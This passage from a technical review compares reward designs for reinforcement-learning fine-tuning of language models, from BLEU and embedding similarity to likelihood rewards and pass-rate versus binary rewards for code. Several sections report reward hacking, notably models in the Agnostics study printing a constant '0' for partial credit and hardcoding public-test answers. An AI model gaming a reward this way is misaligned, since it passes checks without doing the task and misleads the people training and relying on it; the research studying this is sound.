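
The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so BLEU with five references comes close to the reward models but probably doesn't match them. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o already gave more than 72%.

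The reference's length matters as well as its quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro was stronger than many of the other models, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the responses scored against them, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. Agreement fell as the gap in length grew, with a correlation of −0.78. A response much shorter than the reference loses most of its score to the brevity penalty, whatever its quality.

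BLEU can reward correct facts and formatting as well as style. One prompt asked for the world's population in 2000 in Ukrainian and in English. Of two responses, the one that labelled both languages and gave the figure of 6.1 billion scored 0.18, and the other scored 0.10. Both scores are low, but the better response scored higher. BLEU could reward the fact and the format here because both were short strings that a good answer had to contain.

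That advantage disappears in mathematics, where Chang and colleagues found poor agreement in a larger sample of 18,219 comparisons. They suspect this is because equivalent expressions look too different. Wrong answers that look too similar to the reference are at least as serious a problem. A 200-word solution that matches the reference except for the final number has a BLEU score of 0.995, while a correct solution that uses another method might score 0.2.

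### Training on BLEU

For the training experiment, the team collected 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, and kept the 5,000 on which the starting model had the lowest BLEU scores. People wrote a little under half of the references in the larger pool, and language models wrote the rest. The team then ran GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt, using either BLEU or the 8-billion-parameter reward model as the reward. The table shows the average score on four benchmarks of open-ended requests, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

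| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO with random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | not run |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with the reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

Training with BLEU as the reward produced most of the reward model's improvement on the larger Qwen model and rather less of it on the smaller one. The runs with random rewards rule out the explanation that any GRPO run would have helped. A faster implementation of BLEU takes less than a millisecond per response, about a fiftieth of the reward model's time.

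The references used for BLEU can also be used for fine-tuning directly, as in the last row. With the same number of steps, fine-tuning did slightly better than BLEU training on one Qwen model and clearly better on the other, though Chang and colleagues point out that no comparison between the two methods is strictly fair. On two of three sets of factual questions, responses from BLEU training had a better balance of supported claims than those from a single pass of fine-tuning or from training with the reward model. On the third set, they did about as well as the reward model's.

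The team also had two people compare 120 pairs of responses from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of the larger Qwen model. One rated the BLEU version at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, the other in 52.5%. The paper concludes that the two versions are equally good, but these figures count ties in BLEU's favour, so two equal models should score above 50%. The second rater's score suggests a preference for the reward-model version. Both raters were co-authors, although they didn't know which response was which.

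Smaller experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, each with 1,000 prompts, show how much the data matters:

| Prompts or references | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 |
| Prompts with the highest BLEU scores | 33.4 |
| Random prompts | 40.7 |
| Prompts with the lowest BLEU scores | 45.3 |
| Lowest-scoring prompts, five references | 44.2 |
| Lowest-scoring prompts, Claude's references | 42.4 |
| Lowest-scoring prompts, Gemini's references | 34.6 |

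Training on prompts where the model already scored well didn't help. On these prompts the rollouts probably differ mostly in wording, and GRPO magnifies those differences. The five references, which raised agreement with users, brought no gain over the dataset's own single reference.

Gemini's references were nearly useless for training, probably because they averaged 670 tokens and the model could write at most 512. Rollouts were therefore too short, and the easiest way to raise the score was to write up to the limit. The length limit should leave room for an answer as long as the reference.

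### Why a crude metric can be enough

A BLEU score of 0.18 is little evidence of whether a response is good. Some prompts have only one naturally phrased answer and others have thousands, so a fair answer to one prompt can outscore an excellent answer to another. GRPO avoids comparing scores across prompts by subtracting the group's average, which removes the effects of the prompt's difficulty and the reference's style. As with patches, the metric only has to score better rollouts higher on average.

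A rough estimate of the remaining signal assumes that half of a group's responses are good and half are bad, and that the scores of each half follow bell curves of equal width. If BLEU scores a good response above a bad one 74.2% of the time, good responses get an average advantage 0.83 higher than bad ones. The difference would be 0.95 at 77.6%, the better reward model's rate of agreement, and 2 with a perfect binary check. By this estimate, BLEU provides nearly nine tenths of the reward model's signal, which fits the results on the larger Qwen model.

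The estimate probably overrates both, because the Chatbot Arena pairs came from different models, while eight rollouts from one model resemble each other more and are harder to rank. The calculation also treats BLEU's errors as random, but BLEU consistently favours the reference's vocabulary. BLEUBERI's runs were short, at 1,250 steps of four prompts each, and a longer run would give the model more time to exploit that preference.

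### Comparing meaning with embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The obvious reward is the cosine of the angle between the vectors of the output y and the reference y\*:

R(y, y\*) = E(y) · E(y\*) / (‖E(y)‖ · ‖E(y\*)‖)

The cosine similarity between the embeddings of the response and the reference is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, and unlike BLEU it can be high for a paraphrase. Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, used this reward to train three models on 100,000 examples from each of two instruction datasets, Tulu and Infinity. They computed the embeddings with two encoders, one with 33 million parameters and the other with 8 billion. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval, adjusted for the judge's preference for long responses.

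| Model and data | Supervised fine-tuning | Cosine, small encoder | Cosine, large encoder | Fine-tuning, then cosine (large) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu | 4.1% | 8.6% | 7.2% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Tulu | 8.3% | 16.4% | 14.2% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Tulu | 14.1% | 19.1% | 20.1% | 20.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Infinity | 14.9% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Infinity | 21.0% | 26.3% | 30.4% | 31.9% |
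| Qwen2.5-32B, Infinity | 37.1% | 35.9% | 42.2% | 46.5% |

Fine-tuning combined with the cosine reward scored highest in every row. The cosine reward alone usually beat fine-tuning, but the adjustment for length accounts for part of its lead. For Qwen2.5-7B on Tulu, the unadjusted win rate rose only from 6.7% to 8.1%, while the average response became about 40% shorter.

The cosine reward worked poorly for Llama on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Fine-tuning on Tulu raised Llama's score from 18.0% to 58.4%, but the cosine reward raised it only to 20.6% with the small encoder and lowered it to 13.7% with the large one. Two responses on the same topic have similar vectors even if only one of them keeps to the word limit. Qwen2.5-7B did learn to follow more of these instructions with the cosine reward, so the result also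 depends on the starting model. Applying the reward after fine-tuning avoided the problem and brought Llama to 65.8%.

The small encoder also reads only the first 512 tokens, so nothing after that point affects the reward. To guard against endless repetition, the program gave −1 to any response that repeated a passage longer than both 100 characters and a tenth of the reference.

RLSR didn't compare the cosine reward with BLEU or any other word-based reward. The nearest evidence comes from Chang and colleagues, who trained on both BLEU and BERTScore, which uses embeddings to match individual words instead of whole texts. With the same five references per prompt, the models trained on each reward scored 44.2. On this evidence, a designer who already has good references gains little from replacing word overlap with embeddings.

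### When word overlap beats embeddings

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) found that embeddings did considerably worse. Its method, FLIP, scores a response without a reference answer. It shows a small language model only the response and asks which instruction probably produced it. The reward is the similarity between the guessed and real instructions. If someone asks for the animal that symbolises the United States and the response is "pandas", the guessed instruction will probably mention China, which lowers the similarity.

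The team tried several similarity functions on RewardBench 2, a test in which a scorer must pick the best of four responses and random guessing is right 25% of the time.

| Similarity function | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Word F1 | 37.4% |
| BERTScore | 36.1% |
| ROUGE-L | 35.2% |
| BLEU | 34.9% |
| A 32-billion-parameter model as judge | 31.8% |
| RoBERTa embeddings of the whole text | 27.7% |

Word F1, the simplest function, performed best, and whole-text embeddings did barely better than chance. According to the paper, this is because instructions are short and a single name can change what they ask for. "New York City" and "Los Angeles" have similar embeddings because both are large American cities, but word F1 distinguishes a question about one from a question about the other.

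This result may not hold for other embedding methods or longer texts. RoBERTa is an older encoder that wasn't originally trained to give similar sentences similar vectors, and BERTScore, which keeps a separate vector for each word, came close to word F1. The texts were also instructions of only a sentence or two, where each word matters more to the meaning than in a page-long answer. For short references full of names, dates and places, though, word F1 looks like the better first choice.

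Word overlap is a sensible score only when the two texts should match. The team also tested the overlap between the instruction and the response, which a model could maximise by repeating the instruction. Using this score to pick the best of 16 responses on a set of everyday requests lowered quality from 30.0 to 24.7, while using FLIP raised it to 31.5. As a GRPO reward, FLIP with a 1.7-billion-parameter model raised the average score on five benchmarks from 62.3 to 64.6, compared with 63.5 when the same model rated each response directly.

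A scorer trained for the job is much more accurate than FLIP, but training one can take a lot of data. On the same parts of RewardBench 2, FLIP with the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 averages 36.3%. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scorer built on the same model, averages 62.3%, but it was trained on 26 million preference pairs. Wang, Brahman and colleagues recommend a trained scorer wherever one fits the domain.

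### The probability of the reference answer

A likelihood reward measures how probable the reference answer is given the model's reasoning, and doesn't use the model's own answer. After the model writes its reasoning, the program appends the reference answer and computes the probability the model assigns to each token of that answer. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes the rationale that useful reasoning should make the correct answer more likely. The method needs no second model and can score any text that has a reference.

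Let t₁ to tₙ be the probabilities of the reference's n tokens. The main versions of the reward are

probability = t₁ · t₂ · … · tₙ

average probability = (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ) / n

log-probability = log t₁ + log t₂ + … + log tₙ

They react very differently to an unexpected word and to a long reference:

| Token probabilities | Probability | Average probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tokens at 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.90 | −0.5 |
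| Four at 0.9, one at 0.05 | 0.033 | 0.73 | −3.4 |
| Four at 0.9, one at 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.72 | −5.0 |
| 200 tokens at 0.80 | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.80 | −44.6 |
| 200 tokens at 0.82 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.82 | −39.7 |

The plain probability of the whole reference answer equals the average exact-match reward the model would earn over many answers sampled after the same reasoning. Computing it directly avoids the noise of sampling one answer. But a single synonym can reduce it to almost zero, so *RLPR* (2025) uses the average per-token probability instead. For a 200-token reference, the plain probability is effectively zero whether or not the reasoning helps. Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't fix this, because the tiny constant in GRPO's denominator is far larger than the rewards.

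*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on two models with 3 billion parameters each, using RLOO. The first two result columns below show accuracy on short-answer mathematics problems, averaged over both models and two problem sets. "Greedy" means the model always picks the most probable token of the answer, and "sampled" means it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. The last two columns show results for Llama-3.2-3B on written proofs. Perplexity falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the reference proof, so lower is better.

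| Training | Short answers, greedy | Short answers, sampled | Proofs, perplexity | Proofs, tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 10.9% | 3.62 | 474 |
| Exact match | 41.4% | 41.0% | not reported | not reported |
| Probability | 42.8% | 40.0% | 3.62 | 470 |
| Average probability | 42.8% | 34.1% | 3.05 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 42.6% | 30.7% | 3.04 | 9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no reasoning | 13.5% | 8.4% | 3.04 | 5 |

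On short answers, all three likelihood rewards did about as well as exact match under greedy decoding, but the log-probability reward fell ten points behind under sampling. Like the logarithmic score for forecasts, it severely penalizes confident mistakes, so the model learns to leave some probability on every plausible answer. Sampling sometimes picks one of the less likely answers, which greedy decoding ignores, so greedy decoding is the better choice with this reward.

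On proofs, the plain probability taught the model nothing, as the table of token probabilities would suggest. The other two rewards matched supervised fine-tuning, but the model had almost stopped reasoning. The gradient of the expected log-probability helps to explain why this still worked. It has two parts:

log π(a\*|p, z) · ∇log π(z|p) + ∇log π(a\*|p, z)

where π is the model, p the prompt and a\* the reference. The first part is ordinary reinforcement learning on the reasoning. The second is supervised fine-tuning on the reference. A likelihood reward thus shows the model the reference answer, which the other rewards in this section never do. Once the reasoning has shrunk to nine tokens, only the second part has any real effect, and the designer is paying reinforcement learning's price for fine-tuning.

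Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that, before training, longer reasoning was associated with a lower log-probability of the reference, which would push the model towards shorter reasoning from the start. On short mathematics answers the reasoning length recovered later, but on proofs it never did. Penalising short reasoning or strengthening the KL penalty kept the reasoning long but made the results worse. The team says it has no complete explanation. It also notes that *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* used a related reward and eventually beat fine-tuning on long answers, after about ten times as much training.

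### Using likelihood to score the model's own answer

Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, use the same probabilities to judge what the model actually wrote. Their reward, CER, rests on the idea that two answers probably mean the same thing if the same reasoning leads to both. The program takes the M solutions s₁ to s_M that the model has sampled for a question and gives an answer a the reward

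R(a, a\*) = Σⱼ π(a|sⱼ) · π(a\*|sⱼ) / Σⱼ π(a|sⱼ)

This is the average probability of the reference, with more weight on the solutions that are likely to end in a. Here is an invented example with three solutions and the reference "14":

| Answer | Probability after s₁ | After s₂ | After s₃ | CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| fourteen | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.78 |
| 13 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.22 |

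"Fourteen" is an unlikely way to write the answer, but it scores almost as high as "14" because it follows from the same solutions. BLEU would score it zero against "14".

Xiao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 50,000 university-level questions from fields such as physics and finance, and separately on 7,500 mathematics problems. The table gives the average accuracy on six benchmarks, four of them in mathematics.

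| Reward | General questions, 4B | General questions, 8B | Mathematics, 4B | Mathematics, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 46.5% | 49.5% | 40.5% | 44.7% |
| Rule-based checker | 47.6% | 51.7% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
| Trained verifier model | 47.7% | 51.8% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Probability of the reference | 44.9% | 48.4% | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| CER | 48.7% | 52.3% | 47.6% | 50.8% |
| Average of CER and the rules | 49.0% | 52.5% | 48.2% | 51.4% |

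CER clearly beat exact match everywhere. It beat the rule-based checker by only about a point or less on general questions and scored slightly lower than the checker on mathematics. These last two differences are small enough that a second training run could change them.

The plain probability did worse here than Kwiatkowski and colleagues' results would suggest, partly because of the baseline. On mathematics, it beat exact match by 4 to 5 points but lost to the rule-based checker, which also accepts equivalent forms of the reference answer. On general questions, it lost even to exact match, and neither paper explains why.

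CER can reward a wrong answer that comes from nearly correct reasoning. One training question asked how many positive multiples of 7 below 1,000 end in 3. The right answer, 14, received a reward of 0.752, while 13 received 0.313 and 94 almost nothing. The multiples run from 63 to 973 in steps of 70. There are 13 steps, so a solution that forgets to count the starting number ends in 13, and the reward gives partial credit for that reasoning. Xiao and colleagues attribute the reward to 13 being numerically close to 14, but the formula doesn't measure numerical distance. Whether the partial credit helps depends on the other rollouts in the group.

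The reward also takes time to compute. Training the smaller model on the general questions took 67.4 hours with 16 solutions per question, compared with 45.2 hours for exact match. Using only four of the 16 solutions cut this to 55.6 hours and still gave 48.0% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 46.4% with one solution, where the weights cancel and the formula reduces to the plain probability of the reference.

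All of these questions had fairly short answers, and the two general benchmarks were multiple choice. CER multiplies token probabilities, as the plain probability does, so it should also shrink toward zero on a page of prose. BLEU and embeddings have stronger experimental support for answers of that length.

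## Deciding between all-or-nothing and partial credit

Unit-tested code is the best place to compare binary rewards with partial credit, because both can be computed from the same test runs. A program that passes 17 of its 20 tests gets 0 under a binary reward and 0.85 under the pass rate. Switching between the two requires no other change to the training. Comparisons on other tasks usually change more than whether partial credit is given. In SWE-RL, for example, exact match gave no partial credit, and it would also have rejected almost every patch that worked.

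Partial credit lets a model learn from groups of attempts in which none succeeds, which are common on hard problems. The main objection is that a program can pass many tests without being close to a working solution.

### Rewarding the pass rate

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained three models on 3,521 contest-style programming problems from LeetCode and LiveCodeBench and tested them on 403 newer ones. Each run made 768 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 rollouts per problem, or about 14 passes through the training problems. Only the reward differed between runs, and none used a KL penalty. The table shows how often a model solved a test problem in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts.

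| Model and method | One attempt, binary | One attempt, pass rate | 16 attempts, binary | 16 attempts, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

With GRPO, the DeepSeek model learned faster from the pass rate at first, but the lead disappeared as training went on. With RLOO, the early lead was smaller. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation amplifies partial credit while full successes are still rare.

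By the end, the two rewards were within 0.3 points of each other on single attempts, except for Qwen3-4B, where the binary reward led by 2.2 points. With one result per combination, that gap could be due to chance. The results for 16 attempts are more consistent, with the binary reward ahead in all four comparisons by 1.7 to 2.3 points, or seven to nine problems. But all four comparisons used the same test problems, so they aren't independent.

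Partial credit didn't help the model solve many more hard problems either. After the two GRPO runs on the DeepSeek model, both versions could solve 2,650 of the training problems and neither could solve 774. The binary version alone solved another 52, and the pass-rate version alone solved another 45.

The team also tried two variants on this model. Giving harder tests more weight resulted in 40.4% with a single attempt and 55.3% with 16 attempts. Using the pass rate for the first 256 updates and the binary reward afterwards resulted in 40.6% and 57.8%, practically the same as using the binary reward throughout. A designer who wants the early speed can therefore probably start with the pass rate and switch later without ending up with a worse model, but shouldn't expect a better one.

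### Why a richer signal didn't help

Li and colleagues ruled out one explanation for the similar results, that a problem's tests tend to pass or fail together, which would make the pass rate close to a binary reward in practice. Among groups with any difference in reward, 77.5% contained at least three different values, and 47.2% of their rollouts had a pass rate strictly between 0 and 1.

They then examined the direction of the updates. They took an early checkpoint from the pass-rate run and looked for problems where none of the 16 rollouts passed every test. A stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote a fully correct program for 392 of these problems. For each one, the team made a single small GRPO update from the 16 failed rollouts and measured

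Δ = log π′(y) − log π(y)

where y is the correct program, π the model before the update and π′ the model after it. A positive Δ means that the update made the correct program more likely.

With the pass rate as the reward, Δ was almost always close to zero because some updates from single rollouts made the correct program more likely, others made it less likely, and the effects largely cancelled out. When the team added a reworded copy of the correct program to the group and gave it a reward of 1, Δ was clearly positive under both rewards.

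That last result is almost guaranteed, since training on a reworded copy of a program should make the program more likely. The near-zero result is more informative, but it concerns only one solution, written by another model. The same update might have made a different correct program more likely, or have helped only after several steps. A binary reward would have produced no update from these groups, so the probe can explain why partial credit brought little benefit, but not why the pass-rate models did worse with 16 attempts.

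A possible explanation for that lies in the groups that do contain a success. Suppose one of eight programs passes every test, four pass 90% of them and three pass 20%. The advantages are:

| Programs | Binary reward | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| One that passes everything | +2.65 | +1.00 |
| Four that pass 90% | −0.38 each | +0.71 each |
| Three that pass 20% | −0.38 each | −1.29 each |

When the reward is the pass rate, the four failing programs together get almost three times as much upward push as the correct one. If the failing programs share a flawed approach, training makes that approach more common even though the model has found a better one.

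### Does a higher pass rate mean a nearly correct program?

One problem in the study asks for a grid in which each cell holds the product of all the other cells, modulo 12,345. One rollout multiplied all the numbers into one enormous integer and divided by each cell in turn, and it passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another rollout contained a logical error and passed fewer tests, even though it was closer to the correct solution and would have been easier to repair.

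To see how common this is, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare every failed rollout with the correct program. They counted a rollout as helpful if it was close to the correct program and small changes could plausibly fix it, and as harmful if it used a different algorithm, was too slow or relied on tricks that fit the tests. Of the 392 problems, 318 had rollouts of both kinds. In 116 of those (36.5%), the best harmful rollout passed more tests than the best helpful one. In 225 of all 392 problems (57.4%), at least one harmful rollout had a positive advantage while at least one helpful rollout had a negative one.

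The 57.4% sounds worse than it is, because a group counts as a conflict if it has just one misplaced rollout of each kind. Suppose a group has four helpful and four harmful rollouts, and each independently has a 70% chance of landing on the right side of the average. The chance that at least one harmful rollout is misplaced is 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%, and the same holds for the helpful ones, so 58% of groups would have at least one of each. A pass rate that places rollouts correctly 70% of the time would therefore produce about as many conflicts as the team found.

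The figure also depends on the judge. When GPT-5.4 replaced DeepSeek-R1, the share of problems with conflicting advantages fell to between 21.5% and 26.6% across four versions of the instructions. The share in which a harmful rollout ranked highest was steadier, at 28.8% to 37.4%. The pass rate thus seems to be a noisy but still somewhat useful measure of progress.

### Giving rare tests more weight

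*Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found that the plain pass rate did worse than a binary reward. However, its method, VeRPO, made partial credit worthwhile by weighting the tests differently.

Wang and colleagues observe that most tests are easy. On 53% of the problems in TACO, a collection of programming problems, Qwen3-8B passed more than 90% of the tests at least 80% of the time before any training. The pass rate counts every test equally, so a program can gain more by handling the easy cases reliably than by making progress on the hard ones. They call this cardinality bias.

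Easy tests that some programs fail raise the group's average reward, which makes it harder for progress on a hard test to lift a program above that average. This bias is especially strong when one mistake makes a program fail dozens of easy tests at once. A test that every program passes doesn't contribute to the bias, because it raises every reward and the average equally.

VeRPO gives test j the weight

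wⱼ = exp(−2ρⱼ) / Nⱼ

where ρⱼ is the share of the group's programs that pass the test, and Nⱼ is roughly the number of tests with a similar ρ. (The exact form is Nⱼ = Σₖ exp(−(ρⱼ − ρₖ)²/2σ²), summed over all tests, where σ sets how close two values must be to count as similar.) The numerator favours hard tests. The denominator ensures that a hundred tests of equal difficulty together count about as much as one.

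In the paper's example, 95% of programs pass each of 100 easy tests and 20% pass each of 10 hard ones. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, while program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones.

| Score | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty weights only, exp(−2ρ) | 13.5 | 10.8 |
| VeRPO's weights | 0.13 | 0.41 |

Weighting tests by difficulty alone still favours program A, because there are so many easy tests. VeRPO favours B, which is right if passing hard tests is the better sign of progress, but it isn't certain that it is for a program that fails half the easy tests.

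In the main experiments, the model could make up to four attempts at each problem and saw the test results after each. VeRPO adds two advantages. One compares the weighted test score of each attempt with the group's average. The other compares a binary reward for eventually passing every test, reduced by 5% per attempt. Neither divides by the standard deviation. The results for Qwen3-8B on two sets of contest problems separate the parts:

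| Reward | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, standard GRPO | 30.5% | 31.6% |
| Pass rate only | 29.6% | 29.4% |
| VeRPO's weighted tests only | 31.1% | 37.6% |
| VeRPO's binary part only | 30.6% | 34.7% |
| VeRPO's binary part and pass rate | 32.0% | 35.8% |
| VeRPO's binary part and difficulty weights only | 30.6% | 35.1% |
| Full VeRPO | 33.1% | 40.4% |

Full VeRPO beat standard GRPO by 8.8 points on Codeforces, but not all of that gain came from partial credit, since VeRPO's binary part alone gained 3.1 points. Adding the weighted tests gained another 5.8, whereas adding the plain pass rate gained only 1.1 and adding difficulty weights only 0.4. Correcting for the number of similar tests therefore mattered most. This may be why Li and colleagues saw no benefit from giving hard tests more weight.

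VeRPO's average lead over GRPO on six benchmarks was 1.3 points when the model had one attempt per problem in both training and testing, compared with 3.1 points for four attempts.

### Stopping the credit at the first failure

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, trained models to revise their own programs, using another form of partial credit. If a problem has n tests and a program passes k of them before its first failure, the three rewards they compared are:

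pass-or-fail = 1 if k = n, otherwise 0

linear = k/n

squared = (k/n)²

They trained Qwen3-4B-2507 with each reward, using the same data and groups of eight. The table shows single-attempt results on two LiveCodeBench sets, one of 167 problems from late 2024 and January 2025 and one of 175 later problems.

| Reward | Earlier problems | Later problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 62.7% | 55.2% |
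| Pass-or-fail | 64.2% | 55.4% |
| Linear | 68.2% | 59.9% |
| Squared | 70.4% | 61.6% |

At first sight, this contradicts Li and colleagues. But the linear reward is much stricter than the pass rate, because it ignores every test after the first failure. If a problem has 100 tests in random order, the average rewards are:

| Tests failed | Pass rate | Linear | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
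| 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 16 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

Fu and colleagues' rewards are closer to all-or-nothing than their names suggest, because a program that fails 16 tests gets almost nothing. The order of the tests also affects the reward. If they run from small inputs to large ones, the slow grid program would pass the first 84% before timing out and earn 0.84 under the linear reward and 0.71 under the squared one. With fixed tests, a program that fails the first one gets nothing even if it passes all the others.

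The binary run is also an unusually weak baseline. Training with the binary reward improved results on the later problems by only 0.2 points. When the models could revise their answers repeatedly at test time, the model trained this way solved 61.4% of the later problems, compared with 62.1% for the untrained model. By contrast, binary rewards in Wang and colleagues' experiments raised accuracy on Codeforces from 22.7% to 31.6%. If many of Fu and colleagues' training problems were too hard for any rollout to pass, partial credit could help more than it usually would.

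The studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Two of them tested the plain pass rate as the whole reward, and neither found that it produced a clearly better final model than a binary reward. Partial credit helped when it gave more weight to rare tests or gave little reward to programs that failed several tests.

Researchers still disagree about whether partial credit can raise final performance or only speed up learning. Li and colleagues trained long enough for partial credit's early lead to vanish, but a shorter run would have made that lead look like a gain in final performance. Running VeRPO's weights and RefineRL's squared reward for 768 updates in their set-up would be a good test.

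### Credit that a model can earn without solving anything

The pass rate at least measures whether a program gives right answers. Some designers also reward easier achievements, such as code that runs. Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Agnostics* while training Qwen3-4B to solve contest problems in Lua, a less common programming language. A program earned 1 if it passed every test and 0.2 if it ran without an error but printed a wrong answer.

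The average earned from the partial reward rose faster than the average earned from correct programs. Many of the outputs that the team inspected ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0", often after announcing a "draft" answer. Both runs with partial credit ended below the run without it:

| Reward | LiveCodeBench problems in Lua | Held-out Codeforces problems |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 23.0% | 24.8% |
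| With 0.2 for running, first run | 18.6% | 13.3% |
| With 0.2 for running, second run | 20.2% | 15.6% |

The first column is weak evidence. Two other binary runs with the same group size and temperature scored 19.9% and 21.6%, so part of the gap may be luck. The drop of at least nine points in the second column and the printed constants are more convincing.

A reward of only 0.2 can do this damage because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes the bonus count as much as a full reward when no program in a group is correct. Once a group contains a correct program, the bonus does little harm. With one correct program, three that run but are wrong and four that crash, the advantages are +2.53, 0 and −0.63. The damage therefore comes from hard problems, which are also the ones partial credit is supposed to help with. RLOO would keep the bonus at a fifth of the full reward, but printing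 "0" would still be the easiest way to earn some reward.

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs that passed only the public tests, which are the examples in the problem statement. Models tended to learn to write the answers to those examples directly into the program. The team kept the binary reward for all its main models.

Yang (2026), in *Physics-R1*, compared a binary reward with a more elaborate one on physics problems. The binary reward is 1 if the final answer is the right letter, is within 1% of the right number, or is an equivalent formula. The five-part reward is

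R = clip(answer + format + dimensions + symbols + conservation, −1, 1)

where the last four terms concern the formatting of the answer, consistent physical dimensions, well-formed formulas and violations of conservation laws. "Clip" means that totals outside the range from −1 to 1 move to its nearest end.

Yang trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with each reward for 60 steps, using 16 rollouts per problem. These are the results on four sets of open-ended problems:

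| Benchmark | Before training | Binary | Five-part |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 23.9% | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| OlympiadBench, physics | 39.3% | 45.4% | 40.5% |
| PhysOlym-A | 8.0% | 25.6% | 19.2% |
| PhysUniBench, open-ended | 35.3% | 37.0% | 37.7% |

The five-part reward beat the binary reward by 0.3 and 0.6 points on two multiple-choice tests. The comparison used only one random seed. Across that binary run and two more, the standard deviation was 6.4 points on PhysReason, 1.7 on PhysOlym-A and 1.5 on OlympiadBench. The large gap on PhysReason is therefore less reliable than the smaller gaps on the two olympiad sets.

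Yang argues that the extra terms matter only when they change the order of the rollouts in a group, and that they mostly reorder wrong answers. A wrong answer with tidy formatting and sensible units then outranks another wrong answer, regardless of which has the better physics. The first claim is too strong, because GRPO's advantages also depend on the spacing of the rewards. The second is plausible, and the clip adds to the effect. If a correct answer already gets a reward of 1, the clip stops bonuses from raising it, but they can still separate the wrong answers.

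The training set-up also favoured the binary reward. Yang removed the problems that the model always or never solved, about 22% of the total, so fewer groups would have tied under a binary reward. Partial credit can add the most on problems that the model never solves.

In 2015, Caicedo and Lazebnik used a binary reward instead of a graded one to train an agent to find objects in photographs by moving a box step by step. The agent received 1 for a move that increased the box's overlap with the object and −1 otherwise, because the raw changes in overlap were too small to show it which moves were good. This problem may not carry over to GRPO, which, unlike their method, rescales rewards within a group.

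### Can partial credit teach something the model almost never does?

With a binary reward, a model can't learn from a success it never samples. Partial credit could in principle lead the model to success in small steps. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two artificial tasks with a measurable starting probability of success.

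In the first task, the model has to produce a particular film quote. The binary reward checks whether the output contains the quote, with a penalty for length. The graded reward uses the edit distance to the quote. This table shows how often four models produced the quote before and after training with the binary reward:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
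| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Qwen2-7B made no progress for about 40 steps and then learned the quote almost perfectly. The models that started below 0.5% learned it poorly or not at all. With the edit-distance reward, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%.

The graded reward did worse than the binary one when the model didn't need partial credit. The team also fine-tuned a version of Qwen3-1.7B on the quote, so that it started at 14%. This version reached 98.7% with the binary reward but produced the exact quote less often with the graded one. Clay and colleagues suggest that edit distance gives too little extra reward for an exact match over a near miss.

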